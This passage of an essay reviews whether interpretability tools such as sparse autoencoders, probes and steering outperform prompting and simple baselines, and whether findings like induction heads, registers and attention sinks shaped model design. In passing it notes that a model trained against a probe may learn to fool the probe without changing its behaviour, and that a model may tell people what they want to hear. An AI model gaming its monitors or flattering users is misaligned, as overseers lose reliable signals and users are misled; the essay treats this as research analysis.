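which is 1.5 for marks of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any mark is zero. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" forever. For methods with an adjustable strength, the team chose the best strength for each concept on half of the ten requests and scored it on the other half.

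The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection column gives the AUC, as in the table on skin lesions.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning a small edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small addition to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
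| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

On average, prompting steered better than every other method, and the SAEs were far behind. Using the training examples to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept may not be one the model uses to produce it.

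Three methods that read activations did beat prompting at detection, where prompting meant asking another language model to rate the text. But the best of the three only subtracts one average from another, which takes access to the model's internals and no understanding of them. The detection scores may also be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, and Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a trained detector could partly have learned to tell the two models' writing apart, which may be why counting words did so well.

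Wu and colleagues had little reason to want this result, since they include two of the researchers who developed causal abstraction, though they were also introducing a method of their own, ReFT-r1. They attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to the labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. LoReFT also complicates the comparison, because Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired the family of methods it belongs to.

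### Probes with scarce, skewed, noisy or shifted data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs do better as probes when data are poor. They might, because if a feature already stands for a concept, a probe should need few examples to find it and should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The 113 yes-or-no tasks included deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline made the front page. Most of the results are for Gemma-2-9B, and the team repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

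For each task, they trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared it with five standard methods trained directly on the activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

They used a test they call the quiver of arrows. A practitioner tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and reports its score on new test data. The team compared practitioners who had SAE probes among their methods with those who did not. Choosing the method on validation data avoids the illusory gains that researchers commonly get by trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data.

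With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the conditions harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** they trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- **Class imbalance:** "yes" examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** they reversed up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted data:** on eight tasks, they tested on a different kind of text, such as a translation.

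SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. For label noise and shifted data, the team compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, because the validation data would have misled the practitioner. On shifted data, the SAE probe often did worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. A person would probably have labelled the feature "living rooms", but it responded mostly to the English words.

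Stronger baselines also removed some apparent successes. When the SAE probe was allowed to use every token of a prompt, it beat probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. Against an ordinary probe that also used every token, its share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who "really wanted SAEs to win", describe being repeatedly tricked by promising results.

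SAEs had one success that was harder to dismiss. A single feature that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and those labels often turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression also found such errors, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the examples that three language models judged to be mislabelled.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, not a verdict on SAEs. They also note that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve probes only slightly.

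### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Scaling SAEs to larger models used to be one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team tested whether SAEs could help with a safety task, detecting when a user wants something harmful from Gemma 2 9B. Their training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying). The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Both sets included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to put a harmful prompt into capital letters.

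An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, while one on about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new kinds. Further training the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. This probe was the same kind of classifier as the successful one but did significantly worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information, as in the example with two numbers.

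After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, as part of a wider shift towards judging methods by what they achieve on tasks. It suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but it didn't call them useless. SAEs had helped the team spot formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and removing those differences probably improved the linear probe too.

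Marks objected that the experiment was not a fair test of understanding. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier based on a few sensible concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. In his view, a fair test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use, as in SHIFT. He also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method, since nobody looks at what it learned. A member of the team replied that the gap still counted against SAEs, because people care about detecting harmful intent, and the probes worked while the SAEs did not.

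### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

A high score on an interpretability benchmark may have little bearing on these comparisons. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), sets two kinds of challenge across four tasks and five models. One is to find the circuit for a task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a contest that used MIB, the score combines faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. A method that reproduces the model's behaviour with small circuits scores higher than one that needs most of the network.

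The other challenge is to find where the model stores a particular variable, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. The score depends on whether changing the variable at the proposed location changes the model's behaviour as expected. Distributed alignment search, which rotates activations before swapping values, did best. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. Like the best detectors in AxBench, distributed alignment search has the advantage over SAEs of learning from labelled examples.

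The benchmark can show that one method locates a mechanism more accurately than another, and its comparison with plain neurons is a useful control. However, it doesn't measure whether anyone can use the mechanism to do something that a prompt couldn't do with less effort. For example, finding the perfect circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John would earn an excellent score without making the model any better at completing them.

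Its scores also have the same weaknesses as the tests behind them. In the 2025 contest, nonlinear methods for locating variables raised scores substantially. These methods may have found variables that the model stores in complicated ways. But a sufficiently flexible map can also match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

### Finding concepts nobody asked for

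All these tests begin with a concept the researcher has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the negative results. A person who can name a concept can write a prompt about it or collect examples of it. An SAE may be more useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for, since it offers a long list of concepts to search.

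Their best evidence is a study of which properties of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, chose the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or the same procedure without the SAE, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. But the findings were about headlines and readers, so the study is better evidence that SAEs are useful for analysing data than that understanding a model improves the model.

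Other discoveries do concern models. In one example that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers asked a language model for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active immediately after the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Experiments that changed these features supported this. In another case, an SAE helped researchers find that people's ratings of model responses, collected for training, often favoured toxic ones, which a developer would want to know before training on the ratings.

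SAE errors also matter less in discovery, because a person can check a suggestion without the SAE. If a feature labelled "surprise" seems to predict clicks, researchers can label the headlines for surprise themselves and test the prediction. Surprise may still predict clicks even if the feature misses half of the surprising headlines, though missing that many would make the feature a bad detector.

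Claims of discovery need strong baselines as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find that the AI texts in a dataset for telling AI writing from human writing were, oddly, more likely to end with a full stop. They could reach the same conclusion with logistic regression, by looking at the words that activated the classifier most. In a reply to Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't use a model's internals.

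Marks thinks most of interpretability's value comes from a different use, in cases where developers know the cue they want to remove but have no data that separates it from the right reason, as when every nurse in the data is a woman. In another of his examples, a model that tells people what it believes and a model that tells them what they want to hear may give the same answers on all the available data. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often if developers put as much effort into creating better data as into interpretability.

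### A 2026 rematch

SAEs have since done better at AxBench's task. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought poor labels had held SAEs back. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They dropped rare tags and kept up to 50 of the best matches, preferring features with a strong effect on the model's output. Then they used these features to steer Gemma-2-9B.

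On several of the websites, the SAE features scored about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA and far higher than its figures for SAEs. Prompting still scored higher overall. The gap mostly closed on the part of the score for including the concept, so much of the remaining overall gap presumably came from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products.

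The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA's score is for AxBench's original concepts, while the new SAE scores are for simpler ones. Prompting did better on the simpler concepts, and LoRA might have too. The method also selected concepts by how well an SAE feature matched them, which is a reasonable way to find good features but not a fair way to choose test concepts. It also used tagged posts, which gave up some of the SAE's advantage of not needing labels.

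In other 2026 tests, methods that use a model's internals have done at least as well as methods that don't. Preventative steering, for example, at least matched inoculation prompting. If the two do equally well, most developers should choose the prompt.

### A fair test

A fair test would put as much care into the simple methods as into the new one. Researchers who spend months improving a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and an afternoon on the baseline will usually find that the SAE wins. They should also use the "quiver of arrows" test, which measures whether adding the SAE to a set of existing methods improves results when the method for each task is chosen without seeing the test data. A tool that wins on only a few tasks can still be worth having if people can tell in advance which tasks those are.

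The task also has to leave room for improvement, and the linear probe left little because it already detected harmful requests almost perfectly. The most informative tasks would be ones where prompting and behavioural tests fail. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is not yet clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the important failures that other methods miss.

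Cost can change the ranking. An SAE is expensive to train but can then serve many concepts, while a supervised method needs new examples for each one. Each example in AxBench cost less than \$0.00006 to generate, so 144 of them cost under a cent. If an SAE cost \$10,000 to train and label, it would have to replace the examples for more than a million concepts to recover that cost from the savings on examples alone. Including the cost of computation for the supervised methods would lower this number, but probably not enough to make an SAE cheaper for someone with a dozen concepts. Prompting costs almost nothing to set up but adds text to every request, so steering might be cheaper for a model that answers billions of requests.

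Comparisons should also include labour. Someone may have to read hundreds of features, check their labels and try them at different strengths, time they could have spent writing prompts or collecting examples. Researchers could count the hours each method takes, as Joshi and colleagues did for highlighting and labelling, and report how much each method harms the model's other abilities relative to its gain.

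Discovery needs a different experiment, because a fixed list of concepts would give the answer away. One group of researchers could plant faults in some models and leave others sound. Several teams, not told which models are which, would get the same hours and computing budget. One team could use SAEs, another could only question the models and search their training data, and a third could use everything. The organisers would count the faults that each team found and confirmed, and subtract points for false alarms on the sound models so that a team couldn't score well by reporting faults in every model.

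## Whether understanding has changed how models are designed and trained

A finding about how models work can be valuable even if the tool that produced it performs worse than prompting, because developers may use the finding to build a better model. Orgad and colleagues argue that developers now improve architectures mostly by trial and error, and that interpretability could narrow the search. Potts thinks it already has. His examples include an image classifier from 2013 and better state-space models, vision transformers and steering, although prompting still steered models best in AxBench. The designers' papers are the best check on these claims, because they record what the designers learned, what they changed and whom they credit.

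### Pictures of an image classifier

The network that set the ImageNet benchmark record in 2012 was convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wrote that without knowing why such networks worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. They devised a way to draw what a unit responds to. They kept one activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to the pixels.

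Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of a copy of the 2012 network exposed two problems. Its first filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling a signal too sparsely, because the first filters moved four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The new pictures were cleaner, and the share of images whose correct label was not among the model's five best guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

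Zeiler and Fergus explicitly credit the pictures for the change, which follows closely from what the pictures showed. However, their network also had denser connections in its middle layers, and the shorter steps make the first layer apply its filters at about four times as many positions, so either may explain part of the 1.6-point improvement. They don't report testing other filter sizes and steps chosen without the pictures. Their best-known error rate, 14.8%, came from combining six models, one of which had larger middle layers that they found by trying different sizes. Other teams achieved lower error rates in the 2013 ImageNet competition.

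### Induction heads and state-space models

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, the head makes "Potter" more likely. Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in 2021 and 2022 and argued that they account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead carries a summary of fixed size, the state $x_i$, and updates it with each new input $u_i$ to produce an output $y_i$:

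$$x_i = Ax_{i-1} + Bu_i, \qquad y_i = Cx_i + Du_i.$$

This takes much less computation for long texts, but until 2022 such models were clearly worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two small tasks related to induction heads. In one, the model has to output the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2".

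The first two columns of the table give accuracy on these tasks for small two-layer models. The other two give perplexity on ordinary web text for 12-layer models. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
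| S4D (older state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not recall what came after a particular token or compare tokens across the sequence, so they designed a layer, H3, to do both. To learn the pair "a 3", one part of the layer stores the previous token. A multiplication lets the 3 enter a longer-lasting memory only if that previous token was "a", and another multiplication outputs the 3 only when "a" appears again.

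H3's designers credit the work on induction heads for the tasks, and H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer. But the tasks are an imperfect guide to language, because Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks and better on real text. Adding two attention layers to each model also nearly erased H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces, with perplexities of 19.6 for H3 and 19.8 for Gated State Spaces. Fu and colleagues used such hybrids for their larger models, so most of those models' success may come from combining H3 with attention.

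Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a later state-space model. Gu and Dao (2023) broadly confirm this in *Mamba*, writing that they built on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". Selective copying requires a model to remember certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. Gu and Dao note that researchers introduced this task in 2019 under another name.

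Both tasks pointed to the same weakness. In earlier state-space models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same for every token, so the model could not decide what to keep. Gu and Dao made the update depend on the input. In a simplified case, it becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the state and $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the current token $x_t$. At 0 the model ignores the token, and at 1 it forgets everything before it. This change raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%. Mamba learned the induction task on sequences of 256 tokens and still solved it perfectly on sequences of about a million, while no other method coped with more than twice the training length. On a set of language tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, compared with 59.1% for a transformer of the same size from the Pythia family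 and 61.7% for one more than twice as large. Against a stronger transformer recipe, Mamba was about equal.

Gu and Dao took the form of Mamba's gate from recurrent networks, an older type of model, rather than from interpretability research, and they mention earlier attempts to let the update vary over time. The main obstacle had been speed, because updates that vary with the input rule out the usual shortcut for training on whole sequences at once. Much of Mamba's contribution is an algorithm that makes the calculation fast on graphics chips. Interpretability helped the designers see what to aim for, but most of the methods came from other fields.

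### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, did better than its predecessor at most tasks but surprisingly badly with LOST, a program that uses a model's internal features to find objects without labelled examples. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a small number of strange tokens.

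About 2% of the tokens had activations roughly ten times larger than the rest. They appeared in dull areas of the image, on patches that looked like their neighbours. The team trained probes on both kinds of token:

| What the probe predicted | Ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Model of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
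| Type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The outlier tokens had lost information about their own patches and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues inferred that large models learn to recognise patches that carry little information and use their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. They therefore added a few extra tokens, called registers, which correspond to no patch and which the model discards at the end. When they retrained three kinds of model with registers, the outliers disappeared.

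The gains varied by task and model. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score for labelling every pixel in a scene rose from 46.6 to 47.9. The other two models barely changed on these tests. On one test of object discovery, DINOv2 improved from 35.3 to 55.4 and DeiT-III from 11.7 to 27.1, but OpenCLIP fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

This is the best case on Potts's list, because the explanation predicted that extra tokens would remove the outliers, and the prediction could have failed. But the explanation deserves only part of the credit. Darcet and colleagues point out that *Memory Transformers* had proposed the same mechanism for translation in 2020, without studying outliers. They also say they could not fully determine which aspects of training cause the outliers.

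Later work has adopted registers but questioned the original explanation of what they do. *ViT-5* (2026) uses four registers by default in a new family of vision transformers, and attributes its clearer attention maps mainly to registers together with a better way of encoding position. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to a trained model without retraining it. Its experiments also suggest that one token can provide most of the benefit of four trained registers, whose main role may be just to hold large activations. If so, Darcet and colleagues were right about where the problem lay and what would fix it, but less right about what registers do.

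### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) discovered similar behavior in language models while trying to make them handle endless conversations, and described it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. While generating text, a model stores results for earlier tokens, and the simplest way to save memory is to delete the oldest. When the team kept only the results for the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158, meaning its predictions had become useless.

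The cause lies in how attention divides its weight. A head gives token $i$ the weight

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ measures how relevant the token is. The weights always add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to look at must still put its attention somewhere. Models learn to put it on the first few tokens, which every later token can see. Deleting those tokens forces the unwanted attention onto the others.

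Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, and perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. The method needs no retraining and ran up to 22.2 times faster than recalculating the stored results for every new token. However, the model still can't use the deleted text.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" also describes three small models trained from scratch. One was trained with a special token at the start of every text to serve as the attention sink. It reached a perplexity of 18.01 by keeping only that token, while the ordinary model had to keep two tokens to reach 18.05. The special token was therefore convenient but didn't improve predictions. According to MIT HAN Lab, the research group behind the method, the open-weight models that OpenAI released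 in August 2025 include an attention sink mechanism. This is good evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI gained.

The later history of attention sinks shows how easily a design can be credited to a purpose it didn't start with. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes the gated attention in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model as an attempt to address sinks. But the gate's designers, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), wrote in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that they wanted to know what gates contribute to attention, and they compared more than 30 variants. The most effective variant multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the current token.

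With this gate, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761. Enlarging another part of the network added twice as many parameters as the gate did, but lowered perplexity only to 5.964. The average share of attention on the first token also fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the gate. They explain the gains by the gate's mathematical form and by the fact that it shuts off much of the output. Their analysis may help others design better gates, but they found this one by comparing variants, as developers usually do.

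### Choosing data and disturbing activations

Influence functions' contribution to better models is less disputed, because their scores can be used directly to choose training data. Agia and colleagues, who needed only 33% of the demonstrations in their robot-learning result, used a method called *CUPID* (2025). It scores each demonstration by its estimated effect on the robot's performance, and the team used the scores to filter out bad demonstrations and select good ones. They also tested whether a dataset chosen this way would suit a different robot model, π0.

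The robot result shows that most of the demonstrations were unnecessary, but a developer can drop the low-scoring ones without learning what was wrong with them or how the robot's network works. A fair test of the explanation would compare it with a simple rule for choosing the same number of demonstrations, such as keeping those that finished the task fastest. Orgad and colleagues describe a related use, by Zhou and colleagues, that draws more on theory. Zhou and colleagues started from evidence that transformers carry out a form of optimisation internally when they learn from examples in a prompt, and used influence functions to find which examples help.

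Latent adversarial training is a weaker case. Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model only for attacks that its developers think of. The latent version alters the activations instead of the inputs. If $h$ is the first part of the network and $g$ the rest, training solves

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(g_w(h_w(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

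which means finding the worst small disturbance $\delta$ to the activations and then adjusting the weights to withstand it. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper and colleagues report that this made image and language models more robust to new kinds of attack and to trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), without any examples of either. They also found cases where training for robustness made models more vulnerable to failures that it didn't cover.

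Orgad and colleagues say this work built on insights into how models represent concepts internally. Those insights are a reason to expect the method to work, since a small change in activations may correspond to a meaningful change in the input. But the method dates from 2018, and it can be used without knowing what any activation means. The program searches for the disturbance and nobody has to interpret it, just as nobody looks at the gradients in Ross's penalty.

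### How other researchers cite interpretability

A list of successes can't show how common they are. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach and colleagues, 2024) examines how other researchers cite interpretability papers. According to a summary by Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, researchers do cite these papers, but the influence is mostly conceptual, and in most citations they do not credit the work with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

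Citations are a rough measure of influence. A conceptual citation may matter a great deal, as with Gu and Dao, who took little more than an intuition from induction heads. Citations can overstate influence, since some are courtesies in an introduction and had no effect on the work. They can also understate it, since a developer who adopts an idea at a company may never publish anything. Still, if interpretability regularly changed how people build models, one would expect more than a minority of citations to mention such a change.

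### The Bitter Lesson

Some sceptics, citing Sutton's Bitter Lesson, doubt that even real gains will last. They argue that if interpretability leads to carefully customised designs, larger and simpler models will eventually make them obsolete. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier fits this pattern, since it used a particular arrangement of filters for one benchmark and lost its lead within the year.

To show that insights need not lead to customised designs, Potts gives the example of positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens. An absolute encoding gives each position its own label. A model that has learned labels for 4,096 positions has none for the next one, and no amount of extra computing power changes that. Rotary encodings avoid the problem by rotating the numbers that a head compares. If the head turns a query at position $m$ by an angle $m\theta$ and a key at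 position $n$ by $n\theta$, the match between them is

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (m-n)\theta\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them before the rotation. Only the distance $m-n$ matters, so the same rule works at any position. According to Potts, researchers found such schemes by studying the transformer and what it had learned, and the schemes helped to make today's very long inputs possible.

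The example is evidence against the claim that scaling alone is always enough. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, since Potts says only that interpretability guided this research "in a broad sense". Better position encodings alone didn't solve the problem either. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which rotary encodings performed poorly on texts longer than those in training.

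Registers are a better reply to the Bitter Lesson because they encode no human knowledge about images, and the model learns how to use them. In DINOv2, the outliers appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training, so scaling up created the problem that registers solve. Mamba's gate is similarly general. The lesson is a much stronger argument against methods that specify what a model should pay attention to, such as penalties based on human highlights, than against changes that remove an obstacle to learning.

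### Interpretability signals in training

Developers could also use what they read inside a model to guide its training directly, for example by rewarding it when a probe indicates that it believes its own answer. Eric Ho sets out this ambition in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He compares current training to giving a tree fertiliser and letting it grow wild, and hopes interpretability will make it more like growing a bonsai, with developers shaping a model's internal representations as they form. He also wants tools that trace a fault to its cause and more efficient ways to pass on only the wanted behaviours to a new model.

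The 2025 essay reports no model trained in this way, and Goodfire's business depends on the idea. The nearest results come from persona vectors and concept ablation, which change activations during fine-tuning to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers changed the model's activations to measure its behaviour, not to improve it. Training against an internal signal can make the signal less reliable, since the model may learn to change the probe's output without changing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

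### The model nobody built

For all these claims, nobody can see the model that developers would have built without the finding. Someone might have tried smaller filters on ImageNet anyway, and the 2020 work on memory tokens might have reached vision transformers without any study of outliers. Qiu and colleagues' work on gated attention shows that a systematic search can remove attention sinks even when that isn't its goal. Published cases also overstate the benefits of understanding, because researchers seldom write papers about insights that led to worse models.

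A finding can be useful even if it points to a technique that already existed, because developers have far more ideas than they can test and it can help them choose which one to try. Zeiler and Fergus needed about 12 days to train one network on a single graphics card. Trying nine combinations of filter size and step would have taken that card more than three months, but their pictures suggested one combination that worked. Large companies can run many such trials at once, so a finding saves them less time, though each trial costs far more at their scale.
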